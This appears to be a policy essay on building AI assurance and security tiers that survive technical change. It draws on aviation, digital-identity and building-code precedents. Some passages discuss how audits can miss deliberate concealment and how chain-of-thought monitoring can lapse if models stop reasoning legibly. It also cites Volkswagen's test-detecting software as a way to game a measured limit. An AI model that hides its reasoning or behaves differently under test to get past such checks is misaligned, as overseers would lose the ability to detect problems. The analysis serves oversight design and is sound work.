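| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through its API, the model's written reasoning, some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that take sophisticated elicitation; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
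| AAL-2 | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of logs, records of compute use, interviews with staff | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models in full, training data, relevant internal communications | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties; tampered hardware supply chains |
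| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques unknown to the designers of the checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At each higher level, auditors leave fewer assumptions untested. At AAL-1, they mostly assume that the company's statements are true. At AAL-2, they assume that the areas they sampled are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, they assume that the monitoring works as intended and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. At AAL-4, the remaining assumptions should be few and narrow.

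A definition of this kind is largely independent of method. An insurer can decide whether to accept, for example, the assumption that the company isn't lying without knowing how the auditors tested the model. An audit can also be misleading about the company even if it is valid for the system it covered. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may approve a well-protected public product without examining a riskier internal model, or that the company may change a filter the week after the audit. The higher levels are meant to rule out more of these errors.

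But Brundage and colleagues also list techniques. AAL-3 includes thorough interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) and cryptographic records of training. AAL-4 adds hardware attestation, in which a chip provides cryptographic evidence of what it is running, and destructive tests of sample chips for tampering. They expected AAL-3 to be possible in early 2027 at the soonest and AAL-4 in late 2027, both only with large investments. The upper levels therefore name techniques that nobody has yet shown to work at the required scale.

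### When a listed technique fails or a better one appears

Suppose researchers discover that their interpretability tools give misleading results on a new kind of model. Auditors could still use the tools and complete that item on the AAL-3 list, but completing it would no longer show what it was meant to show. Judged by its assumptions, the audit would no longer fully reach AAL-3, because it would also have to assume that the tools work. Conclusions about the model's internal workings would lose much of their support, but a finding that the company had hidden no major training runs could survive because it would rest mainly on compute records.

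A flaw in hardware attestation might do less harm, because AAL-4 auditors also make unannounced inspections, use several independent teams and pay whistleblowers who report hidden computing power. How much less would depend on whether those checks could catch what attestation missed. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when a key assumption fails, but this works only if the auditors wrote the assumption down. An auditor who took it for granted that attestation works might not think to withdraw the finding.

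Suppose someone invents a cheaper way to verify what a company's chips have been doing. If the list defines the level, an audit that uses the new technique falls short of AAL-4 however good its evidence is. If the assumptions define the level, the audit qualifies as long as it leaves no more untested than attestation did. Brundage and colleagues seem to favour the second reading, since they call the listed access "typical" and want auditors to be free to choose specific methods. They also propose a body to supervise auditors, which would be an obvious choice to decide whether a new technique is as good as an old one.

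The minimum duration could become outdated too. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to reduce the cost of audits. If AI systems could review in a week the records that now take people several months, a minimum of several months would be a poor measure of how thorough an audit was. But some parts of an audit need time to pass, such as checking that a company keeps following its own rules after the auditors' first visit.

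Of the items on the list, the model's written reasoning is the easiest for developers to remove by accident. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an auditor can read those steps for signs of a problem that the answer alone doesn't reveal. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that changes in how developers design or train models could end this opportunity. OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in September 2026.

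If a future model did most of its reasoning in a form that people can't read, a company could give auditors all of the model's written reasoning and they would still learn little from it. The auditors could carry out the same three-week AAL-1 audit with the same formal access, but they would be relying almost entirely on the model's answers and behaviour. Unless they said so in their report, a buyer who compared it with last year's would have no reason to think the evidence had become weaker.

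## How to design technology-neutral tiers

An auditor who reads a model's written reasoning depends on developers continuing to build models that write it out. Drafters who want to avoid this dependence often try not to name particular technologies. Lawyers call this technology neutrality and have argued about it for decades, mostly over telephones, copyright and electronic signatures.

### Three meanings of neutrality

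Reed (2007) observed in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* that supporters of neutrality use the term in several senses. Three of them matter for tiers.

The simplest form of technology neutrality is equal treatment. *Achieving technological neutrality in drafting legislation* (Lawn, 2014) describes it as writing rules that neither require nor assume a particular technology. Its counterexample is a 2008 Western Australian provision that let officials serve certain notices by fax or email if the recipient agreed. The provision didn't allow text messages or Facebook, although courts have accepted Facebook for serving other documents.

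Technology neutrality can also mean equal effect, where a rule has the same result for techniques that do the same job. For example, a card payment can be authorised with either a signature or a PIN. A rule can treat techniques equally and still affect them very differently. Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment standard did not ban open weights but might have ruled them out in practice. This effect seems justified because released weights are harder to safeguard.

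Lawn also describes "equivalence of risk", meaning that someone who relies on an electronic document should face no greater risk of forgery than someone who relies on paper. This is close to the condition for a tier to remain valid when the method changes, which is that systems with the same measured result are equally likely to cause harm.

The third sense is durability, meaning the rule keeps working without amendment. A rule can be neutral in one sense but not the others, as a training-compute threshold shows. It treats all training techniques equally, since an operation counts the same whichever technique uses it. But it affects a distilled model differently from an equally capable model trained from scratch, and it becomes a worse guide to capability as methods improve.

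No wording is completely neutral. Lawn quotes the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, who argues that drafters can't write precise rules for every technical variation because they can't foresee them all. Bennett Moses also notes in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) that not every new technology leads to litigation, so drafters mainly need to worry about changes that would break the link between a tier and the risk.

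### How neutral wording goes wrong

Neutral wording can cover things its drafters never examined. The legal scholar Paul Ohm gives an example in his contribution to Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010). In 1994 Congress required telecommunications carriers to build systems that the government could lawfully wiretap. Legislators were worried about digital telephone switches, which took up almost all of the hearings, but they wrote the law in general terms. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended it to broadband and to some internet telephone services. Libraries and universities feared they would have to build surveillance access into their own networks, but a court upheld the decision. Even if the extension was good policy, Congress had considered very little evidence about the internet.

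The same thing could happen to an AI tier if a drafter thinking of chatbots approved "any AI system that passes a misuse evaluation". That approval would also cover agents that work unsupervised for days, although nobody had checked whether the evaluation was informative about them.

Ohm also worries that people who treat neutrality as a principle stop asking whether a distinction had a purpose. A 1978 surveillance law restricted American agencies far more when they intercepted foreigners' communications from a cable than from a satellite. Officials told Congress that almost all transoceanic communications had gone by satellite in 1978, and that the later move to fibre-optic cables had therefore extended the law by accident. Congress removed the distinction in 2008. But several specialists pointed out that undersea cables had also carried many calls in 1978, so the distinction might have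 been deliberate. Ohm doesn't claim to know which account is correct, but he suspects that Congress failed to find out because it had already accepted that neutrality was better.

Old assumptions can also survive in neutral wording. American copyright law has used technology-neutral default rules for about four decades. Greenberg writes in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* that the law has still needed many revisions, and that officials and courts have applied it inconsistently to technologies that are equivalent in substance.

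A definition that names no technology can still be easier to apply to some designs than to others. US copyright law gives owners control over public performances of their work by any device or process. The television company Aereo gave each subscriber a separate tiny antenna and a separate recording of each programme, and argued that it was only making thousands of private transmissions. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2014, but three justices dissented. The definition would have been much easier to apply to a company that sent everyone the same signal.

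Greenberg proposes "technological discrimination", in which legislators write neutral rules for a known domain of technology and let courts and agencies decide whether to extend them to inventions outside it. In *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing*, Linford (2016) replies that some of the errors Greenberg blames on neutrality happened because judges didn't follow it faithfully. He also doubts that Greenberg's changes would solve the problems as fully as Greenberg hopes.

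Ohm suggests naming the technology more often, at least in surveillance law. When people move to a new technology, the old permission stops applying and the government has to go back to Congress. He calls this a technology sunset. It works only if a tolerable background rule applies in the meantime, and for American surveillance that rule is mainly the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches.

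Whether a technology sunset would improve a safety tier depends on whether an approval or a trigger lapses. If an approval names a technique, a developer who uses a different one must show that it is safe. The EU's exemption for older mutagenesis techniques, for example, did not extend to gene editing. But when the trigger for a duty names a technique, developers who use another one escape the duty, which is how Scotts' bluegrass avoided American review. There is therefore a good case for writing triggers in general terms and approvals in specific ones, even though this isn't neutral in the sense of treating techniques equally.

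Dickinson (2026) argues that the law must not try to keep up with technology, however fast it moves, because forecasts are unreliable and early legislation brings biased enforcement and regulatory capture. The unreliability of forecasts is a good reason not to build a tier around a guess about the next method. But the general legal tools he prefers mostly apply after someone has been hurt, so they are poorly suited to harms too large for any company to pay for.

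### Six design principles

These objections, together with the redesigns in other fields, suggest six principles:

- Define each level by the outcome it should secure, the capability that makes a system dangerous, or the threat a system must withstand.
- Keep accepted techniques in a separate list that experts can amend without changing the level.
- Grade separate properties on separate scales.
- Write down the assumptions on which the level rests.
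- Say which changes force a reassessment.
- Set a date for reviewing the scheme.

Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, recommends a similar approach for information technology law, with several layers of legislation, a mixture of abstract and concrete rules, and periodic evaluation. He treats neutrality as a trade-off between how long a rule lasts and how much certainty it gives people now. The right balance depends on how fast the technology is changing and how urgently people need certainty, among other things.

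A list of accepted techniques gives companies much of their certainty about how to comply. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) points out that a rule requiring a particular component is easy to understand, but a company may have to guess which technology would achieve a required result. This is especially hard for small companies, so some neutral rules include examples of technologies that qualify. DO-178C's supplements serve a similar purpose for aviation software.

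Drafters also have to choose whether to define tiers by outcome, capability or threat. Caputo and colleagues would define AI tiers by the estimated likelihood and severity of harm where possible. They think this may suit cybersecurity, because minor AI-assisted attacks will probably come before major ones and give analysts some data. Where nobody can estimate harm well enough, they would use representative scenarios, or capability if scenarios also fail. Each fallback is easier to apply but measures harm less directly.

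### RAND's security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) defines security levels by threat. It identifies 38 ways to steal a developer's model weights, then defines five levels by the attackers a developer at each level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Approximate scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
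| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

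RAND also suggested security measures for each level, but it defined the levels by the attackers a developer must be able to stop. A developer could replace one kind of encryption with another, or move to a new kind of data centre, and still ask whether ten professionals with $1 million could steal the weights.

The definition also covers new methods of attack. Suppose someone releases a tool that lets one person do in a few weeks what used to take ten professionals several months. A developer at SL2 that changed nothing might no longer be able to stop an attacker with $10,000. It would then fall below SL2 by the definition, though it would still appear to qualify under RAND's list of measures. An assessment therefore needs a date, and assessors should try to break in as well as check the list.

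RAND's scale still assumes a particular method, since it describes attackers partly by how many people are involved. It is unclear whether a criminal directing a thousand AI agents should count as one person or a thousand. Assessors could avoid this problem by treating the table as a description of what an attacker can do, but they would then need to update their assessment of each attacker as AI improves.

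Other organisations have built on the levels. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers to RAND's scale when it recommends security for models with particular dangerous capabilities. The SL5 Task Force, a separate group of specialists, has worked on more concrete requirements for the top level.

### Small aircraft without weight classes

Part 23 of the US aviation regulations sets safety standards for small aeroplanes. Before 2017 it divided these aeroplanes into normal, utility, acrobatic and commuter categories, and many requirements also depended on an aeroplane's weight and whether it had piston or turbine engines. This made sense when small aeroplanes were simple and slow, and turbines were mostly on larger, more complex ones. Then manufacturers began building light jets, and later electric aeroplanes, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to write special conditions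 for features that the standards did not cover.

In 2013 Congress told the FAA to modernise the rules. The new version took effect in August 2017 and covers aeroplanes with up to 19 passengers and a maximum take-off weight of 19,000 pounds. It has four certification levels:

| Level | Maximum passengers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1 |
| 2 | 2–6 |
| 3 | 7–9 |
| 4 | 10–19 |

A separate scale divides aeroplanes into low-speed and high-speed, with the line at 250 knots or 0.6 times the speed of sound. The two scales together determine how strict many requirements are. For example, if a multi-engine aeroplane suffers a critical loss of thrust soon after take-off, a low-speed Level 3 aeroplane must still be able to climb one foot for every 100 feet it travels forward, while a Level 4 aeroplane must be able to climb two feet over the same distance.

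The phrase "critical loss of thrust" replaced references to engine failure. Losing one of two engines is critical in a traditional aeroplane, but losing one of eight small motors may hardly matter in an electric one, where a single battery fault might stop several. The new wording specifies the effect, and the designer works out which failures could cause it.

The FAA also changed its approach to spins. Designers of most small single-engine aeroplanes previously had to show that a pilot could recover from one. But pilots who lose control often do so too close to the ground to recover. The new rule requires that these aeroplanes not tend to depart inadvertently from controlled flight. A designer might achieve this with the shape of the wing or with a system that stops the pilot from raising the nose too far.

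Most of the technical detail moved into means of compliance. Manufacturers, regulators and other specialists write standards through ASTM International, and the FAA decides which ones to accept. It accepted the first large set in 2018. An applicant can also propose its own means of compliance, but has to persuade the FAA to accept it. A committee can now revise a standard on electrical systems without anyone amending the four levels.

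Passenger numbers are a much better basis for a level than engine type because they directly indicate how many people on board an accident could kill. They are still a proxy, since they leave out people on the ground, and an aeroplane built only for cargo would seem to belong in Level 1 even if it weighed close to 19,000 pounds.

The redesign also applied only to its own part of the regulations. Engines have a separate rulebook, written for piston and turbine engines, so the FAA had to issue special conditions in 2021 for magniX's electric engines. Air taxis that take off vertically and then fly on wings caused a larger problem. The FAA had been preparing to certify some of them largely under Part 23, but in 2022 it decided to treat them as a special class with their own criteria. The four levels are neutral between kinds of small aeroplane, but not between aeroplanes and other passenger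 aircraft. This is roughly what Greenberg means by neutrality within a domain, and it left the FAA to decide how to certify inventions that did not clearly fit the domain.

### Three scales for digital identity

American government agencies used to grade online identity on a single four-level scale, from little or no confidence in who the user was to very high confidence. NIST's technical guidance set requirements at each level for checking a person's identity at registration and for logging in afterwards. A system's overall level was the lowest that any of its parts achieved.

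This assumed that an agency that needed one kind of confidence also needed the other. A service where people keep a private diary of their drug use, for example, needs a secure login because a stranger who got in could do serious harm, but it doesn't need to know anyone's legal name. With a hardware login key and no identity check, the service would have been graded at Level 1, the same as one protected by a weak password. To reach a higher level, it would have had to collect passports or similar evidence, which would have made a break-in more damaging.

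In June 2017, NIST replaced the scale in SP 800-63-3 with three separate ones, each with three levels:

- Identity assurance grades how well the agency has established who the person is.
- Authenticator assurance grades how well it knows that the person logging in is the one who registered. (NIST also abbreviates this to AAL, but it has nothing to do with the AI Assurance Levels.)
- Federation assurance grades how securely one organisation can pass on the result of a login to another.

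The diary service could now combine the lowest identity level with a high authenticator level. NIST ruled out two of the nine combinations of identity and authenticator levels. A service that has verified people's identities holds personal information about them, so it can't use the lowest authenticator level.

ITSEC and the Common Criteria took the same approach when they separated a product's features from the checking behind them. This approach also makes revision easier, as NIST's response to passkeys shows. Passkeys replace passwords with cryptographic keys, and many of them synchronise across a user's phone and laptop. In 2017, NIST assumed that a key belonged on one device, and its guidance stated that software holding such keys must not make it easy to copy them to several devices. After passkeys became common, NIST published a supplement in 2024 that allowed synchronised keys at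 the middle authenticator level.

The full revision, SP 800-63-4, followed in 2025. It brings synchronised passkeys into the main guidance but keeps them out of the top authenticator level, which requires a key that can't be exported. At the middle level, agencies must also offer users a login method that resists phishing. On the identity scale, NIST added controls against forged images and video, a growing problem in remote registration. On the federation scale, it added digital wallets that users control. Most of these new methods affected mainly one scale, so NIST could respond without changing what the levels on the other scales meant.

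The 2025 edition of the guidance changed the meaning of some levels within a scale. The lowest identity level required no identity check under the 2017 edition but now requires a basic one, and agencies that need no check treat that as a separate case. A service's claim to be at "identity level 1" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the edition.

Whitley, in *On technology neutral policies for e-identity*, argues that the legal approach to neutrality, which aims at certainty, doesn't deal with discontinuous technological change. Passkeys are a mild example. They didn't improve on passwords by being longer or harder to guess, so guidance about good passwords was of little help in judging them. Separate scales limit how much such a change disrupts, but they don't tell assessors which level the new technique deserves. (How a new technique can show that it deserves one is a separate problem.)

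### Assumptions, reassessments and review dates

The other three principles matter because any tier can depend on a method without naming it. Anthropic's limits on outgoing bandwidth, for instance, rely on model weights staying large. A company could record that assumption in a checkable form, such as "copying the weights would take at least ten days at the permitted speed". An engineer who compressed the model would then know that the security assessment needed review. Without that record, she might not realize that compression affects security.

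A useful assumption is specific enough that assessors can tell when it stops being true. "The safeguards remain effective" is too vague to prompt anyone to reopen an assessment, because nobody can tell it has failed until something goes wrong.

Some changes should force a reassessment even if no recorded assumption has obviously failed. Caputo and colleagues recommend classifying AI systems at set points from before the main training run, when developers can only estimate capability, until after release. This would catch a model that turned out more capable than expected, but not necessarily one whose users later found a better way to run it. A scheme could therefore also require reassessment after events outside the developer's schedule, such as a large fall in the price of inference, a new tool that raises scores on the relevant tests, or an incident that the assessors had considered unlikely.

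The list of events that trigger reassessment can easily be too broad. If every software update forced a full assessment, assessors would soon treat it as a formality. Anthropic lengthened its own testing interval for a similar reason. Assessors could first check briefly whether any recorded assumption has changed, and do a full reassessment only if one has.

A fixed review date prompts a review even if nobody has noticed that the technology changed. When Congress removed the distinction between cable and satellite for some cases in 2007, it gave the change a six-month limit because of concern that it had acted in a rush. The limit forced Congress to return to the subject, and in 2008 it passed a longer-lasting law that achieved the same ends with different wording. Ohm considers fixed dates arbitrary and prefers technology sunsets, but those depend on somebody noticing that a technology has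 changed.

If a rule expires automatically on a set date, a deadlocked legislature can remove a safeguard by doing nothing. For a tier that imposes duties, it is safer to require a review and keep the duties in place until the review is finished. Automatic expiry is more reasonable for an approval, because it gives the developer a reason to produce new evidence.

### New Zealand's leaking homes

New Zealand is the standard example of the risks of relying on outcomes. In 1992 it adopted a performance-based building code in place of more detailed local rules. Outside walls had to prevent water from getting in and causing undue dampness or damage, and structural framing generally had to last at least 50 years. A builder could follow an official "acceptable solution", or persuade the local council or a private certifier that another design would meet the code. This arrangement closely fits the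 first two design principles.

During the 1990s, builders increasingly used smooth, sealed claddings with no drained gap behind them. Many of the houses had complicated shapes and little or no roof overhang. Standards also began to allow kiln-dried pine framing not treated against rot. Water got in around windows and through cracks in the cladding, could not easily drain away, and rotted the framing.

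In 2009 the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes were affected, with a possible range of 22,000 to 89,000. It put the cost at NZ$11.3 billion, or about NZ$270,000 per home. Some owners discovered the damage too late to sue, because the law barred claims over building work more than ten years old.

The political scientist Peter May examined the case in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003) and put much of the blame on weak accountability. The code gave builders and certifiers more freedom, but the system around it did too little to hold them accountable for the results. Certifiers competed for work from the builders whose designs they approved, and the damage often took years to appear.

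The performance-based wording can't be the whole explanation. British Columbia had a similar crisis with leaking apartment buildings in the 1980s and 1990s, when Canadian building codes were still largely prescriptive. In New Zealand, the list of accepted means included untreated timber, so a builder who followed the official documents could still build a house that rotted.

More generally, an outcome is useful to an inspector only if she can observe it before she has to decide on approval. A laboratory can burn a sample fire door for thirty minutes before anyone installs it, but nobody can watch a wall for 50 years before approving the house. The inspector in New Zealand had to predict whether the wall would stay dry, so the evidence was mostly a judgement about materials and design, however clearly the code stated the result.

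Tiers based on a measured outcome can also fail. Cary Coglianese, a legal scholar, argued in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017) that the case for performance-based rules was still largely theoretical. One of his examples is Volkswagen. American emissions rules limited how much cars could pollute and left the technology to the manufacturer. Volkswagen installed software that recognised the official test and turned up the pollution controls during it. On the road, some of its diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The limit was technology-neutral, but passing the test didn't show that a car met it on the road.

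### Which principles would have helped

Writing down assumptions would probably have helped most in New Zealand. Untreated timber was acceptable if the frame stayed dry, and a sealed cladding that let in a little water was less dangerous if the frame resisted rot. When builders combined untreated timber with sealed cladding, neither condition held. If the timber standard had stated "only where water that gets behind the cladding can drain and dry", a certifier would have had a reason to question the combination.

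A duty to reassess might also have helped, since the spread of sealed claddings was a visible change in how people built. An early review might have helped too, if officials had opened up a sample of walls after three or four years. A review of paperwork alone would have found little, because the houses had their approvals.

Separate scales would have made little difference, and the first principle on its own made things look better than they were. A tier defined by an outcome needs stricter rules about evidence when harm appears late or is very rare. The list of accepted techniques also needs someone who can add entries and remove them quickly.

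New Zealand's reforms took this approach. The government kept the performance-based code but tightened the system around it, with accreditation for the bodies that approve building work and new requirements for treated timber. It also published a much more detailed acceptable solution for outside walls, which has designers score each wall on six risk factors, including wind, height, roof overhang and the complexity of the building's shape. With a low total, some claddings can go directly onto the frame. A higher total requires a drained gap, and above 20 points the wall needs its own design.

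None of the six principles directly addresses May's main complaint. A certifier who depends on builders for income can ignore a written assumption as easily as an unwritten one, and Volkswagen's engineers understood the emissions test they cheated on. An AI developer has an even stronger conflict of interest when it writes its own tiers, chooses its own evidence and judges whether a new technique qualifies. Technology-neutral wording makes this conflict more serious because it gives whoever applies the tier more to decide.

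## How a new method can earn an existing level

Anyone who applies a tier will eventually have to decide whether a method its drafters never considered qualifies for an existing level. To decide, they need an equivalence showing, which is evidence that the new method gives at least as much protection or confidence as the level is meant to provide.

A new method can qualify for an existing level if it achieves the same result as the old one, even if it looks nothing like it. Regulators could judge twin-engine airliners this way because they could count how often the engines stopped. A similar design is not enough, because a new engine can closely resemble a proven one and still have a flaw the old one lacked. Meeting the old wording is not enough either, since degaussing a flash drive could meet it and erase nothing.

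### Two engines over the ocean

A rule from the piston-engine era required American airlines to keep twin-engine aeroplanes within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, measured at the aeroplane's cruising speed on one engine. By the 1980s, aeroplanes with more engines had no such limit. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), regulators had judged the risk of a long flight by the number of engines, and had based the limit on how reliable engines were when they first issued the rules.

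Engines then became much more reliable. The FAA made its first exceptions in 1977, when it allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean. In June 1985 it set out how airlines could get approval for 120 minutes, which opened routes from the United States to Europe, and in 1988 it raised the maximum to 180. These flights became known as ETOPS, short for extended operations.

Applicants usually earn approval through a record in service. Airlines around the world must have flown the particular combination of airframe and engine for at least 250,000 engine-hours, although the FAA can accept fewer if the applicant has other good evidence. The rate of in-flight engine shutdowns must also be within the limits in the table's second column, which come from the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, the current design standard. The other figures in the table are calculated from those limits.

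| Longest diversion | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Shutdowns expected in 250,000 engine-hours at that rate | Chance that the remaining engine stops during the diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12.5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 5 | About 1 in 17,000 |
| 240 minutes | 0.01 | 2.5 | 1 in 25,000 |

The required rate falls faster than the diversion time rises, so the risk of losing the second engine is lower when a longer diversion is permitted. Applicants for 120-minute diversions whose rate is above 0.02 must also list corrections that would lower it to 0.02.

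Even at the strictest of these rates, shutdowns are easy to observe in a large fleet. Defense Daily calculated that a rate of 0.01 means one shutdown in about 6,200 eight-hour flights. Regulators could therefore use single-engine shutdowns to judge the risk of losing both engines far from land, without waiting for a double failure. At the 180-minute rate, the chance that one of two engines stops during an eight-hour flight is about 1 in 3,100. Multiplying that by the chance that the other stops within three hours gives about one double failure in 52 million flights.

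This multiplication assumes that the engines fail independently and that the remaining engine is no more likely to fail when it works harder. A mechanic who makes the same mistake on both engines would break the first assumption, so the FAA restricts how airlines maintain the two. The FAA also requires three independent sources of electrical power and a warning to the crew if fuel runs too low to finish the flight.

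The evidence has to remain good after approval. The FAA monitors the worldwide shutdown rate for each combination, asks manufacturers for corrections if the rate rises above the target, and can withdraw approval. Under the 1988 guidance, airlines also normally needed a year's experience at 120 minutes before they could fly at 180.

### Approval without a service record

The FAA introduced another route with the Boeing 777, which Boeing wanted approved before it had any service record. Under this "early ETOPS" process, a manufacturer must show that it has corrected the relevant problems found on its earlier aeroplanes. It also tests new technology, flies diversions of the maximum length, and takes the test engine apart to look for damage. The FAA continues to track problems once airlines start flying the aeroplane.

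The shutdown rates are still part of this process, but a manufacturer that relies on analysis has no fleet in which to measure them, so it treats them as design objectives. Its evidence is largely knowledge of how earlier engines and aeroplanes failed, which is useful for another jet engine but would be much less useful for an entirely new kind of propulsion.

Airlines worldwide flew fewer than 1,000 twin-engine ETOPS flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the engine shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level. By 2007, twin-engine aeroplanes had largely replaced larger ones on North Atlantic routes (Flight Safety Foundation, 2007).

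### What the engine count had left out

While developing the twin-engine rules, regulators also had to consider other emergencies far from an airport. Crews divert because of fires, medical emergencies and loss of cabin pressure, and a third or fourth engine prevents none of these. Boeing counted 73 cases of lost cabin pressure in cruise between 1980 and 2000, and 33 of them were on aeroplanes with more than two engines. The existing rules required enough oxygen for a loss of pressure but did not require airlines to plan for the extra fuel needed to reach a diversion airport.

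In 2007 the FAA extended most of the ETOPS requirements to passenger aeroplanes with three or four engines on routes more than 180 minutes from an adequate airport. Operators and manufacturers objected that 35 years of experience showed the rules were unnecessary. The FAA replied that airlines were flying more often over remote regions while diversion airports there were closing. But it dropped the special maintenance programme for these aeroplanes because it accepted that the number and reliability of their engines made it unnecessary. It also exempted all-cargo flights by three- and four-engine aeroplanes from most of the rule because it couldn't justify the cost.

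### Three billion hours

Regulators can apply this approach only if the failures they need to count are common enough. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of p per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−pt). For 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, a failure-free run of that length must have had no more than a 5% chance of happening if the rate were p. So

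e^(−pt) = 0.05, which gives t = ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same multiple, 3/p, and 4.6/p for 99% confidence. For the engine shutdown rate required at 180 minutes, 3/p is 150,000 engine-hours, which is less than the FAA normally asks for. For the rates that high software levels need, the required hours quickly become impossible to accumulate.

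| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One copy on test | 1,000 copies on test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10^-7 | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10^-9 | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

In 1993, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, made a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a system allowed to fail in one of every billion ten-hour missions. A single copy that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. These figures are average waits for one failure, and the target is ten times stricter than the one in the last row of the table. Littlewood and Strigini examined the same problem that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh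 Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, and Ladkin and Littlewood treat the two papers as the standard works on it.

Butler and Finelli also checked whether engineers could shorten the wait by extrapolating. In an earlier experiment, programs had failed less often after each bug was removed. Even if that trend continued perfectly for one of these programs, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

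Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If the versions fail independently and each is wrong once in a million runs, at least two will be wrong together about three times in a trillion. The same multiplication worked for aircraft engines. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more shared errors than independent failures would produce. Butler and Finelli accept that engineers can reasonably expect physical failures in well-separated hardware to be independent, but programming errors come from human reasoning, and people who solve the same problem may go wrong in the same place.

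Testing also can't establish whether the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, but two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. That is hundreds of times more often than independence would predict, yet a hundred years of testing would probably produce no joint failures.

### Why evidence can't be wholly neutral

Butler and Finelli conclude that no experiment can show whether voting among software versions or formal verification works better at such low failure rates. An experiment therefore can't show that the two are equivalent, so the assessor has to rely on indirect evidence, such as code reviews, proofs and knowledge of how the developers worked.

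The value of safety evidence depends on the method. A code review can reveal a lot about software that people wrote, but very little about a neural network's weights. A standard can define a level without naming a technique, for example as "no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours", but its rules for evidence have to depend on the technique the applicant uses.

Graydon and Holloway point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, despite aviation's good record. If nobody knows how much protection the existing method gives, an assessor has nothing definite to compare a new one with. She may end up requiring the new method to resemble the old one, because similarity is all she can check. This is the strongest argument against wholly neutral tiers, but it also calls existing methods into question.

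The argument applies only to levels that nobody can measure. A company with a thousand copies of a product could rule out a failure rate of 10^-5 per hour in less than two weeks if none of them failed, and at that level an assessor could largely ignore how the company made it. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that quantifying software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, and that developers who merely follow a standard may then miss chances to reduce risk, but it doesn't expect quantification to be practical in every case. IEC 61508 is inconsistent about what testing can show. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends statistical testing for the final safety validation of software at SIL 4, while another part of it states that very high reliability is extremely difficult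 to show that way.

### Stating what the old evidence was for

A safety case can make a change of method easier because it separates a claim from the evidence for it. Suppose an aviation standard requires code reviews and test coverage partly to show that the software does nothing unintended. A developer with a new technique can keep that claim, offer different evidence, and argue that the new evidence supports it as well as the old did. The assessor then knows what the replacement has to achieve.

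This argument is the weakest part of many AI safety cases. Feakins and colleagues criticise one template for using evidence to support the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack without an argument connecting the two. They also object that AI safety cases mostly rely on developers finding no problems when they test a finished model. Aircraft engines are safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and tests are only one part of the argument for their safety.

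This point matters particularly for AI because a developer may replace a model within months. Test results apply to the old model, but an argument about how the developer chose and filtered its training data may still apply if the next model uses the same data. But a safety case can't fill a gap in the evidence. If nobody knows whether a training technique reliably prevents dangerous behaviour, the case can only make that uncertainty easier to see.

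The Overarching Properties proposed for American aviation approval use a similar approach with three general claims: Intent (the right specification), Correctness (a system that meets it) and Innocuity (no unacceptable harm from anything extra). *From Skepticism to Understanding* describes them as a framework for evaluating new means of compliance where standards are still developing, and rejects the complaint that they are too abstract to be practical. Wasson and Holloway (2022), in *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)*, explain how to build and judge arguments that a system has these properties. The FAA helped fund this work, but Holloway (2019) says in *Understanding the Overarching Properties* that his explanation of the properties is not official guidance.

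These claims are easier to establish for a narrow system than for a general-purpose AI model. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate Innocuity with a programmer who needs a few trigonometric functions but installs the whole library that contains them. Someone has to show that the unused functions do no harm. If an insurance company uses a general-purpose model to answer questions about its policies, almost everything the model can do is extra, including writing malware and giving medical advice. Intent is also hard to establish, because nobody has a complete specification of what a general assistant should do.

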